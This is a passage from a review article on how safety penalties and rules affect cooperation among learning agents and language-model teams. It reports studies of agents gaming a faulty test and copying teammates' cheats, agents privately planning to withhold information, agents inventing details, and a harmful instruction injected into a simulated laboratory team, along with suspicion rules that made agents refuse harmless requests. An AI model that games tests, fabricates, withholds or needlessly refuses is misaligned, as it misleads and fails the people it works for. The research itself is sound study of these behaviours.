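The strong shield made each agent a more reliable partner, so joint attempts became worthwhile. But the agents also made twice as many lone attempts as they did without a shield. If each lone attempt represented an accident, the shielded team would have twice as many accidents, despite following the designer's rule 95% of the time. This is evidence that a shield can help agents coordinate, but not that it makes them less likely to cause harm.

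Shielding only some of the agents can also help. In groups of five, the number of stags caught rose with the number of shielded agents. The effect was strongest when all five shared one neural network. In that case, training the shielded agents also changed the network that the others used. Agents from separate companies would not normally share a network, so the effect on them would probably be weaker.

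A shield can also lead a group to a worse outcome. Chatterji and Acar tested a game in which players could keep their coins or pay them into a common pot, which was multiplied and divided equally. When the multiplier averaged 0.5, each coin paid in returned an average of half a coin to the group. A shield that made players contribute anyway increased cooperation but lowered the average reward.

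## Penalties among agents with conflicting interests

Forcing players to pay into a pot that lost money made them worse off, but many groups need an incentive to cooperate. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, although all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. Independent learners in such games often end up defecting, so a penalty has little cooperation to disrupt. A penalty on defection can also produce cooperation that would not otherwise develop.

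The same can happen with a safety penalty when the unsafe act is also selfish. For instance, delivery robots from two companies may each save time by cutting across the other's path at a junction. A penalty for cutting across protects both robots and may also get both through sooner. Most of the experiments below penalise selfish moves in games and measure reward rather than accidents, so they support this reasoning only indirectly.

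### A fine on defection

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard social dilemma for two agents. The table gives one agent's payoff when the designer subtracts a fine F for defecting.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 5 − F | 1 − F |

Without a fine, defecting earns an agent 2 more than cooperating if its partner cooperates, and 1 more if its partner defects. Both agents therefore defect and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both cooperated. A fine above 1 removes the gain from defecting against a defector, and a fine above 2 also removes the gain against a cooperator. At F = 3, cooperating is better whatever the partner does, and once both agents cooperate, neither is fined.

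A fine between 1 and 2 turns the dilemma into a contest over who gives way, because each agent does best by choosing the opposite of its partner's move. At 1.5, for example, defecting still earns more against a cooperator (3.5 rather than 3), but cooperating now earns more against a defector (0 rather than −0.5).

A fine above 2 also avoids the problem that stopped the hunters from attacking their prey, because it penalizes defection rather than failed attempts at cooperation. Against a partner that chooses at random, cooperating averages 1.5 and defecting averages 3 − F, which is 0 when F is 3. A new agent therefore learns to cooperate before its partner has learned anything.

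Errors in enforcement weaken the fine. If a monitor catches a share p of defections and wrongly fines a share w of cooperative moves, defecting against a cooperator is worse than cooperating only when (p − w)F is above 2. A fine of 3 works if the monitor catches 90% of defections and wrongly fines 10% of cooperative moves, but it fails if wrongful fines rise to 30%. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) works through a prisoner's dilemma with graduated sanctions, which add more to a defector's sentence with each violation. These sanctions do less harm to an agent that the monitor wrongly fines once, but an agent may still gain from its first few defections.

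For sellers who ought to compete, the designer has to penalise the opposite move. If "cooperate" means keeping prices high, two sellers can sustain it by threatening a permanent price war. With a discount factor γ and a penalty G for each period of high prices, the threat works only if

γ ≥ (2 + G) / 4

Without a penalty, sellers need a discount factor γ of at least 0.5 to sustain collusion. A penalty of 1 raises this threshold to 0.75, and a penalty of 2 makes collusion no better than competition. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists such reward penalties alongside closing communication channels and temporarily excluding offenders. It describes an experiment in which pricing agents incurred a penalty whenever their price exceeded the market average.

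### Who pays for enforcement

A designer who controls the training can subtract a penalty from an agent's reward. Agents with different owners may have to punish each other instead, which takes time or money. Everyone benefits when defectors fear punishment, even those who don't punish, so each agent would rather leave the punishing to others.

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, studied this problem in a version of the common-pot game with five agents, one coin each and a pot that triples. An agent that contributes its coin gets 0.6 back, a loss of 0.4. If each of the other four agents fines a defector δ, contributing is the better choice when 4δ exceeds 0.4, which means δ must exceed 0.1. In the experiments, a fine of 0.3 produced full cooperation even when punishing cost the punisher 1.4. With a fine of 0.2, cooperation emerged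 only if punishing cost no more than 0.4. The 0.1 threshold assumes that all four agents punish, whereas in training they had to identify defections first.

The agents learn to identify defection from their own losses. Each agent trains a network to predict which of a partner's actions would reduce its own reward most, and punishes those actions, more severely when they do more harm. It punishes less often if earlier punishments did not reduce defection. In tests on the Coin Game, an agent gained 1 for taking any coin, but its partner lost 2 if the coin was the partner's colour. The fine was set at 1.1, just above the gain. The pair's total reward was 24.6 with the full method and 0.01 without the network that identifies defections. Removing the rule that adjusts how often agents punish barely changed the total (still 24.6), but this total excludes the reward lost through punishing, which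 the rule was meant to reduce.

A group can cooperate more yet earn less reward, because enforcement uses up some of the reward. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) compared agents that punish whoever wronged them with agents that punish wrongs against others. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation, but direct punishment led to the highest total reward. Rewards may work better than punishment. In simulated populations of 100 agents, *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) found that coordination rose with the budget for either rewards or punishment, but that punishment worked more slowly and less well.

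### Learning to punish before learning to comply

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, trained agents to gather berries worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating one, an agent began earning only 1 point per berry. Agents could also punish each other by firing a beam, which made the user lose 20 points and the target lose 35. Under a rule against the poisonous colour, eating it gave an agent a mark that other agents could see, and anyone who punished a marked agent gained 15 points overall instead of losing 20.

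The researchers compared groups with no rule, groups with this rule, and groups with an extra "silly" rule against a harmless colour. They trained 15 populations of 12 agents under each set of rules, with eight agents playing at a time. Agents without a rule never learned to avoid the poison, because its effect came too late for them to connect it with the berry. Agents with a rule became better at punishing before they began to avoid the forbidden berries.

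The silly rule sped this up by giving agents more violations to practise on. Groups with two rules eventually ate fewer forbidden berries in total than groups with one, and earned more in the middle of training. The difference in earnings was significant in two of ten periods after correction for multiple comparisons. In groups with one rule, more punishment early on was correlated with less poisoning later (−0.79). The correlation was weaker and not significant in groups with two rules.

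Each correct punishment lowered the group's score by 20 points, as much as the poison reduced the value of about seven berries, and each misdirected one lowered it by 55. In an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), some groups with only the useful rule went back to punishing indiscriminately, but groups with both rules did not.

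This is evidence that learning agents can enforce a safety rule, since the rule reduced a measured harm. It is weaker evidence about social dilemmas because berries were plentiful, an agent that ate poison mainly hurt itself, and the designers had already solved the problem of who punishes by rewarding agents for punishing violators.

### Norms learned from public sanctions

Agents can also learn for themselves what to punish. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), every agent sees who punished whom and trains a classifier to predict which behaviour the group punishes. The agent receives a bonus for punishing behaviour the classifier predicts the group would punish, and a penalty twice as large for punishing anything else.

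In one of two test games, sixteen agents planted and ate berries of three colours. A colour grew faster the more of it there was, so the group did best by planting a single colour. Half the agents preferred red and half green, and all of them would rather eat than plant, so they had to agree on a colour as well as share the work. In the other game, agents had to clean up one of two kinds of pollution. A first hit with the punishing beam froze the target for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards took away 10 of its points and removed it for another 25 steps.

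Across 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the pollution game, agents with the classifier settled more clearly on one colour or one kind of pollution than ordinary learners did. They also earned more, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. They punished about as often as ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in the pollution game. The gain came from punishing different targets, so the sanctions worked partly as signals that taught agents what the group expected of them. *Punish and Voice*, which compared punishment, messages and both together in a laboratory game with people and in a simulation, likewise reports that punishment raises cooperation when it comes with a statement of the norm.

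A group's norm may be bad for everyone in it. In some runs, early accidents led the agents to settle on blue berries, which none of them preferred. The norms were also fragile. If the classifier kept learning throughout training, rewards rose early and then declined, perhaps because agents stopped seeing examples of the behaviour they had suppressed. Agents that learned only from punishments they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with public records.

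Tang and colleagues found a worse failure when they tried this method in the Coin Game. Both agents ended up punishing every action to collect the bonus for enforcement, and neither learned to gather coins. With only two players, the "group" that each agent tries to match is a single partner, which may explain why both came to punish everything.

Agents can also learn norms without sanctions. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents inferred rules by watching experienced agents and maintained those rules without punishment as the population changed. But the researchers assumed that agents comply with the rules they infer, and selfish agents might not. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) aims to connect such experiments to evolutionary game theory, where researchers can study which norms survive.

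### Restrained agents and selfish partners

A designer can also build the restraint into the agent's reward. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in pairs, and the moral agents learned from a moral reward instead of the game's payoff. One type of moral agent was penalized 5 for defecting against a partner that had cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise received 0. Another received 5 for every cooperative move, a third received the sum of both players' payoffs, and a fourth was rewarded for equal payoffs. Each pair played 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated every pairing 100 times.

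The first three types always cooperated with one another. Against a selfish learner, their fate depended on the game:

| Game | Both cooperate | Selfish agent exploits its partner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 100% |
| Volunteer's dilemma (mutual defection is worst for both) | over 40% | 56–57% |
| Stag hunt | over 55% | up to 43% |

In this prisoner's dilemma, an exploited agent earned 1 per round and the selfish agent exploiting it earned 4. Two selfish agents earned 2 each, so ranking outcomes by total reward alone would put exploitation (5) above mutual defection (4). The agent that valued equality protected itself by defecting against selfish partners. But it also defected against agents of its own type in half the runs and exploited cooperative agents in 15–20% of runs, although it slowly became cooperative with longer training.

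The agent with the penalty did not have to be exploitable. Its penalty never applies against a partner that always defects, so cooperating and defecting both earn it 0. It probably always cooperated because of how the program chose between equal values. If its reward had also included the game's payoff, defecting against this partner would have earned 2 and cooperating only 1. Against a cooperator, defecting would have earned 4 − 5 = −1 and cooperating 3. The agent could then have defected against defectors without breaking its rule. Tennant and colleagues suggest studying mixtures of selfish and moral rewards but did not test this one.

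In larger groups, restraint may spread from some agents to others. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) found that certain moral types steered selfish agents towards cooperation. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) argues that cooperating unconditionally works only if others are reliably altruistic. Its agents instead estimate how each action changes a partner's expected return and use that influence to reciprocate.

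Researchers are still developing rewards of this kind. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi have extended their moral rewards to language models. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) proposes a reward based on guilt, and *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) aims to get agents to cooperate when they cannot see each other's rewards.

### Rewarding agents for influence

Agents with conflicting interests also have little reason to develop a shared code, since a listener may not benefit from what a speaker chooses to tell it. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to change this by rewarding agents for affecting what others do. An agent's reward became

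r = αe + βc

where e is the reward from the game and c is the agent's influence, calculated like the causal influence of communication but with the agent's moves in place of messages. If the partner turns left 90% of the time after one move and 10% after another, and the agent makes both equally often, its influence is 0.53 bits.

The researchers tested this in two games in which agents gathered apples. In one, somebody also had to clean a river for apples to grow, and in the other, harvesting too greedily used up the supply. In both games, groups with the influence reward earned more than groups without it. In one run, an agent learned to move only when it was chasing an apple, so other agents could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their view.

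In a second experiment, agents could send symbols, and only the choice of symbol earned the influence reward. These agents used symbols more consistently and earned higher game rewards than agents that learned to choose symbols from game rewards alone. In the river game, the best results came from training the symbols on influence with no game reward at all. Messages had above-average influence in fewer than 10% of steps, which suggests that listeners responded selectively. Across 100 training runs and settings, agents that were more open to influence also earned higher game rewards, with correlations of 0.67 in the river game and 0.34 in the other. This does not prove that listening raised their rewards, because better players may have been better at noticing messages.

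Jaques and colleagues caution that an agent could influence others in harmful ways, for example by blocking their path. They consider this less likely with messages, because listeners can ignore misleading ones, but note that this may not hold when agents meet only once. The influence reward also does not always work. Tang and colleagues found that agents with it still took some of their partner's coins. *PIMAEX* (2025) addresses harmful influence by also weighting influence by the affected agent's reward. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), agents instead seek control over their own future and treat others as interference.

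### Would penalising influence do the reverse?

Some safety proposals do the opposite and penalise an agent for changing its surroundings. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes their general form. The designer chooses a baseline, measures how far the agent's behaviour moves the world away from it, and subtracts that deviation, multiplied by a weight λ, from the agent's reward. If the measure includes other agents' behaviour, the penalty resembles the influence reward with its sign reversed.

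None of these studies trained the same agents with and without such a penalty, so any harm to coordination is an inference. The coin-flip game shows how it could happen. Suppose a win earns 1, the sender has a settled code, and both players lose β for each bit of influence that the signals have on the receiver. If the receiver follows the signal with probability q, each player earns

q − β [ 1 − H(q) ]

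where H(q) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability q. The best q satisfies q / (1 − q) = 2^(1/β). At β = 0.1 the receiver should follow the signal 99.9% of the time, at 0.5 only 80%, and at 1 only 67%. The penalty makes the receiver less responsive without silencing the sender. Beginners have little influence to pay for, so they should also be less likely to fall silent than speakers who pay for every message.

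A penalty need not reduce coordination as much as the influence reward increased it. Without that reward, Jaques and colleagues' agents showed almost no coordination through symbols, so a penalty would have had little to reduce. It would probably do more harm to teams with common goals, which use their messages more.

Penalties based on a baseline can also give an agent an incentive to interfere with its teammates, because it can reduce its penalty by stopping any of their work that counts as a deviation. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) avoids this incentive by rewarding the agent for keeping future tasks possible. But according to *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), research on side effects had until then covered only single agents.

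A penalty on harm, rather than on influence, could even encourage cooperation. *Be Considerate* (2021) makes an agent's reward depend on how its actions affect the future welfare and agency of others, so a helpful signal need not be penalized. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that defects against a cooperator gains 2 and reduces its partner's payoff by 3. If the agent's penalty is w times the harm it causes, defecting leaves it worse off than cooperating once w exceeds 2/3.

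The same penalty leaves the agent open to exploitation. Against a defector, defecting raises the agent's payoff by 1 and lowers the partner's by 4, so the agent will defend itself only if w is below 1/4. No single weight makes it cooperate with cooperators and defend itself against defectors. A penalty that applies only to defecting against a cooperator can do both, but the agent has to correctly judge which kind of partner it faces.

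## Safety rules in teams of language-model agents

Language models already share a language when they join a team, and designers mostly instruct them with prompts instead of training them together. A safety rule in a prompt therefore cannot prevent a shared code from forming, the way the message penalty did in the maze. The rule can still suppress cooperation, because agents may refuse requests, withhold facts or write too vaguely to help. But the agents still understand each other, so a designer should be able to restore cooperation by rewording the rule. Learned links between models are an exception, since training can change what those links convey.

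Even without a safety rule, such teams lose some performance, and that loss is the baseline for judging a rule.

### Losses without any safety rule

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured how much a model loses when it has to share a problem with a copy of itself. One copy first tried to solve the whole problem alone. The researchers then split the information between two copies, so that neither could find the answer without the other, and let them exchange up to 50 messages. The tax is the difference between the two results:

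tax = average score alone − average score of the pair

The 32 tasks were puzzles, such as mazes, that a single agent with all the information could usually solve. Among 11 models, the weakest lost about half of their solo success when they worked in pairs, and the strongest lost less. Every model's success fell most on spatial tasks and least on tasks with constraints to satisfy, such as seating plans. On the constraint tasks, two of the strong models did better in pairs than alone.

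Agents in failed pairs typically stated facts that neither had seen, did not ask for missing information, did not combine their two views, or accepted an answer without checking it. In one street-map task, an agent swapped rows and columns and reported walls in the wrong places. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the error carried over into their route. Adding four instructions to the prompt, one against each kind of mistake, recovered about 38% of the tax (95% confidence interval roughly 24% to 52%). One instruction told agents to ask for specific facts, and another told them to write down what they both knew. A safety rule that limits what agents may ask or reveal would conflict with both.

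Some agents withhold information even when they lose nothing by sharing it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave ten copies of a model 20 rounds to complete tasks that each required four pieces of information. The pieces were spread across the team, and a public directory showed who had which. The researchers instructed every agent to maximise the group's revenue. An agent earned revenue only from the tasks it completed, so sending a piece to a teammate did not change its own revenue. A simple program that always asked for pieces, sent them and submitted tasks without delay completed 204 tasks.

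To separate unwillingness from inability, the researchers automated one side of the exchange. In one version, a program requested every missing piece and the agents decided whether to send it. In another, a program answered every request truthfully and the agents only had to ask and submit. The table shows the share of the 204 tasks that the agents completed.

| Model | Normal version | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
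|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was poor at asking and submitting. OpenAI's o3, by contrast, did the task almost perfectly when replies were automatic, but very badly when the team depended on its agents to send information. In 39% of the private notes that o3 agents wrote before acting, they planned to withhold information or use it for bargaining. Notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such plans.

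The results for o3-mini are harder to explain. In the normal version, its agents answered 95% of requests and completed half of the tasks, but they completed only 17% when a program made the requests. The large number of automatic requests may have changed how the agents behaved, so a low score in this condition is not always a sign of withholding.

When senders earned a small bonus, 10% of a task's value, for each piece of information they shared, o3's output rose by 191%, to about half of the maximum. An explicit instruction to ask, send and submit promptly raised o3's output by 83% and doubled that of GPT-5 mini. If an agent has no stake in sharing, a small penalty for disclosing the wrong information might likewise suppress much useful sharing, though Yadav and colleagues did not test penalties.

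Stronger models did not cooperate more in the revenue experiment: across eight models, the correlation between general ability and tasks completed was only 0.16. Sun and colleagues found that stronger models lost less by working in pairs, but each of their pairs worked towards one shared answer. In the revenue experiment, each agent had its own income, and some treated information as something to trade.

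### Making agents suspicious

A common safety rule is to beware of suspicious messages. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, tested such rules in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents with different roles, including a project manager. After the agents had begun their normal research, the researchers sent one of them a harmful instruction, which it could pass on to the others. A run counted as secure if the team never carried out the instruction.

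The researchers compared four defences, which they gave to every agent:

- **Passive instructions** told agents to be wary of suspicious messages.
- **Active instructions** also told them to stop such messages from spreading.
- **Passive memories** were invented records, placed at the start of an agent's history, in which it had received a harmful request and refused.
- **Active memories** were similar, but in these the agent had also warned its colleagues.

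The invented incidents were unrelated to the attack in the experiment. One involved a request to send the laboratory's microscope to an outside address.

To measure cooperation, the researchers took 30 agents partway through normal work, added a defence and sent each agent six harmless but unusual requests. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of 36 runs that were secure, followed by the percentage of the 180 harmless requests that agents accepted.

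| Model | No defence | Passive instructions | Active instructions | Passive memories | Active memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86 / 92 | 72 / 80 | 67 / 88 | 94 / 97 | 81 / 96 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86 / 64 | 100 / 29 | 100 / 43 | 94 / 64 | 92 / 63 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 81 / 98 | 94 / 68 | 92 / 74 | 78 / 97 | 97 / 97 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 81 / 92 | 100 / 26 | 100 / 17 | 100 / 92 | 94 / 92 |
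| GPT-4o mini | 50 / 92 | 69 / 64 | 81 / 78 | 50 / 91 | 86 / 91 |
| Average | 77 / 87 | 87 / 52 | 88 / 61 | 83 / 88 | 90 / 88 |

(The averages are the paper's own. Those for cooperation differ slightly from the mean of the five rows, probably because they include a sixth model.)

On average, both kinds of instruction raised the share of secure runs by about 11 percentage points, but passive instructions reduced the acceptance of harmless requests by 35 points and active instructions reduced it by 26. The trade-off was clearest with the August version of GPT-4o. With active instructions, its teams never carried out the harmful instruction, but its agents accepted only one harmless request in six, which a test of security alone would not have shown.

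Active memories avoided the trade-off, improving average security more than either kind of instruction did while leaving cooperation unchanged. One possible reason is that a memory gives an example of a clearly harmful request, while an instruction to be suspicious gives no guidance on telling dangerous requests from unusual ones. The researchers did not test this explanation. Neither method always worked. Passive memories made no difference to the security of GPT-4o mini, and GPT-3.5 Turbo became both less cooperative and less secure with instructions, although with only 36 runs, chance could explain some of the drop in security.

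The agents in the cooperation test received their defence after they had begun working, so their drop in cooperation cannot come from a failure to learn how to work together. They had the same history and language with and without the defence, but refused more requests with it.

The study probably does not fully measure how much teamwork suffers. Accepting an odd request is only a rough proxy for cooperation, as Peigné and colleagues acknowledge, and they did not measure whether the laboratory's research went better or worse. Most messages in a working team are routine, so a team might lose little by questioning the odd ones, but it could lose a lot if its work often requires unusual requests. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the experiment used only one attack scenario, so the percentages may differ for current teams.

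### Keeping secrets from a partner

Agents that work for different owners often have to collaborate without revealing private data. In *PAC-BENCH*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 100 joint tasks, such as arranging a schedule for two companies. Each agent had private records and a rule about what it must not disclose. The table shows results for each model that started the conversation, averaged over four partner models.

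| Initiating model | Tasks fully completed: no privacy rule | With privacy rules | Single requirements met: no privacy rule | With privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 82% | 71% | 93% | 90% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 51% | 41% | 78% | 72% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 39% | 46% | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% | 33% | 57% | 48% |

With privacy rules, every group met fewer individual task requirements. The two stronger models also completed fewer whole tasks, but the two weaker ones completed slightly more. The evidence that privacy rules reduce performance is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. The paper describes its baseline inconsistently, as collaboration without privacy rules in one place and as the initiating model working alone in another. If the second description is right, some of the difference comes from working in a pair rather than from the rules.

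The agents' conversations show how the rules did harm. In about 35% of the sampled cases, agents protected the data by writing so vaguely that their partners had to keep asking for clarification. Agents also sometimes invented details instead of saying that they could not share the real ones, and Park and colleagues attribute 41% of the task failures in their sample to such inventions. An invented delivery date is worse than a refusal because the partner will plan around it. Rules that give agents an alternative to disclosing, such as replying that the date is confidential, might prevent some of these failures.

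When the researchers removed the privacy instructions from the system prompt, the agents' privacy score fell by 12 points. But asking agents to reason step by step about privacy did not consistently help. About three quarters of the worst disclosures came within an agent's first three messages, before the pair had settled into a way of working.

How much a privacy rule harms a team depends on what its agents choose to withhold. In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), teams of five agents scheduled meetings, each agent with a private calendar. The prompt prohibited agents from sharing exact costs but allowed them to say in general terms that a time was difficult. When some appointments were more costly to move than others, GPT-5.4 Mini revealed little about its calendar but shared the burden of rescheduling least fairly of the seven models. It reported when it was free at least as often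 as other models but mentioned its own costs or constraints far less often (6% against 29%), so its teammates could not tell which changes would be costly.

Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less about its calendar than GPT-5.4 Mini and had the fairest results of any model. Private scheduling can therefore be fair if agents still share the information their partners need to divide the work. This compares different models under the same rules, so differences other than how much they revealed may explain part of the result.

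### Checks by other agents

A designer can have teammates check messages against agreed principles instead of making every agent wary of every message. In *ConstitutionMAS-EC*, agents specialised in finding information, reasoning and verification checked one another's proposed messages against five principles: honesty, collaboration, safety, efficiency and competence. If they found a violation, the sender revised the message and the others checked it again, up to a limit. The team also condensed past criticisms into short lessons to guide later messages.

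The researchers tested the method on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. Compared with the baselines, the method reduced violations of the principles by 50% and the amount of text by 12.6%. In hard settings, it raised logical consistency by 20 percentage points, while accuracy stayed competitive. The reduction in text is surprising because checking takes extra messages. It suggests that the lessons helped agents write shorter messages that needed fewer corrections.

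These results suggest that a check doesn't have to hurt a team if it leads to a better message instead of a refusal. They are weaker evidence about safety. Efficiency and competence also count as principles, so violations could halve mostly because agents ramble less, and the questions gave agents few opportunities to cause serious harm. The checkers also need to be reliable. If all the agents run on the same model, they may overlook the same problems.

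The content of the rules also matters. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes a program that proposed changes to a rulebook, tested them on a simulated society of six agents and kept what worked. After 30 generations, the best rulebook outperformed human-written principles by 123%. This gain is not a measure of safety, because the society's goals included gathering resources and surviving. Agents with this rulebook also communicated far less, again without losing coordination, because the rules were specific enough for them to predict what their teammates would do without being told.

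Agents also need to know what went wrong. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, found that penalising harmful help cut the share of help that did harm from 44% to 24%, but also reduced how often agents helped, from 78% to 71% of tasks. Feedback that identified the cause of the damage cut the harmful share to 21% and raised the rate of help to 87%.

### Cheating that spreads

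Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from their teammates, so their influence on each other is not always worth protecting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to satisfy a test and to report any task they could not complete. In most experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, marked as accepted or rejected.

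In teams of 4 and 16 GPT-5.6 Luna agents, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat in the record went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A controlled experiment with the same model confirmed that the record was the cause, since adding one accepted cheat to it raised cheating from 44% to 96%. The 44% starting rate was so high partly because the prompt said that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. An ordinary description of how a system works can therefore weaken a safety rule in the same prompt. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

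Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents who saw it also cheated. Seeing the code may have suggested to them that the team tolerated cheating, and may also have shown them how to do it. A "rejected" label removes only the first influence.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The gap probably overstates the neighbours' influence somewhat, because most agents did not get their cheating neighbours at random. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But in a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen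 an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record.

This is a reason to put some limits on what agents learn from each other. A designer could hide the shared record or show only work that had passed a stricter check. The experiments do not show how much useful teamwork such limits would prevent, because no honest solution could pass the faulty test and agents therefore had no successful honest work to copy. In an ordinary project, a shared record also spreads good solutions. Cheating rates may also be lower in working systems, since most experiments began with a planted cheat and all of them used programming problems with a single faulty test.

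Cutting off all contact would also block warnings, which are one of the best protections. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. In small teams where the cheat had no label, two warnings reduced the number of agents cheating from 61 to 2 out of 80. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In that case, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat was unlabelled. Warnings also worked only in the team chat, and a note placed above an honest agent's code in the shared record made almost no difference.

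## Designing safety limits that spare coordination

A designer who adds a safety penalty has to decide what to penalise, which agents to penalise and how large to make the penalty. A mistake in any of these can stop a team from working together, even when it could have done so within the safety limit. Most experiments on these decisions penalised unsafe events and measured safety and task success, but few measured communication.

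### Penalising the harm itself

Learning agents avoid whatever is penalized. The crate-lifting robots lost 3 points for every close approach, so they could avoid the penalty only by staying apart. Suppose the designer instead subtracts 30 points for each impact, and one in ten approaches by untrained robots ends in an impact. These robots still lose 3 points per approach on average, and they may still give up before they improve. But they can reduce the loss by approaching more carefully, and once they stop hitting each other, they keep all 10 points for each lift instead of 7.

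Agents must collide to learn from collisions, so designers often penalise a warning sign instead. Distance is a poor warning sign for robots that must work close together. In *CARGO*, Teng, Li and Huang (2026) trained simulated cars to merge onto a motorway, combining a cost for collisions with one based on the time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. The second cost applies only while the gap is shrinking, so two cars can drive close together at the same speed without incurring it.

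A rule against leaking customer data should penalise only messages that contain such data, because penalising all messages can stop agents from communicating early in training. If a team has to send fewer messages, its agents can reserve them for when they predict danger, as they did with the shared blackboard.

### Turning written rules into penalties

Many safety rules exist only as text, and a designer has to turn them into numbers before agents can learn from them. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, developed a method called SMALL that does this in five steps:

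1. A language model shortens the rule to one clear sentence.
2. A program describes in words what each agent observes, such as a hazard three metres to the north.
3. A second language model converts the rule and the description into lists of numbers, which are similar when the texts have similar meanings.
4. A third, small language model judges whether the agent is breaking the rule.
5. The program calculates the agent's cost.

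The cost is

cost = v × max(0, s)

where v is 1 if the small model reports a violation and 0 otherwise, and s rises with the similarity between the rule and the description. An agent near a hazard therefore pays nothing unless the model judges that it is breaking the rule. Training subtracts the cost from the reward, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier.

The researchers tested SMALL on LaMaSafe, a benchmark they built for the purpose. Its agents search a grid, steer robots around obstacles or drive on a motorway under rules from the UK Highway Code. The comparison agents received the rule as an input but no penalty for breaking it. SMALL agents earned similar rewards on the grid and with the robots, and 10–15% less in some of the driving tests. They broke the rules much less often in all three settings.

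The next table shows the results of changing parts of Wang and colleagues' method in a task where two four-legged robots each had to reach their own targets. The simulator counted violations separately, and the agents never trained on these counts.

| Version | Reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| Full SMALL | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| No violation flag v | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Random numbers in place of the rule | 13.9 | 34.5 |

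Without the flag, agents were penalised for being in situations that resembled the rule, whether or not they broke it. They lost more than half of their reward, and the drop in violations was small compared with the variation between runs. This is good evidence for penalising the harm itself, but the paper leaves one discrepancy unexplained. Removing the language model that supplies the flag seems to be almost the same change, yet agents in that test earned a reward of 12.5 with 10.8 violations.

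The version with random numbers shows that the rule's content matters, since agents trained on a meaningless rule broke the real one more often than agents with no penalty. But the study did not test a penalty written by hand, so it does not show whether penalties produced from text are better. It also reveals little about coordination, because the rules concerned single agents or pairs and the robots had no joint task to give up.

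### Dividing a shared violation

Suppose three robots are pushing a package towards a goal and it scrapes an obstacle. If all three receive the same penalty, they may all learn to stop pushing, although only one needed to push in a different direction. A single limit for the whole team helped rovers take different roles, but it does not solve this problem, because each agent still needs to learn which of its own actions to change. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes it as a hard open problem to design individual costs that together provably ensure team safety.

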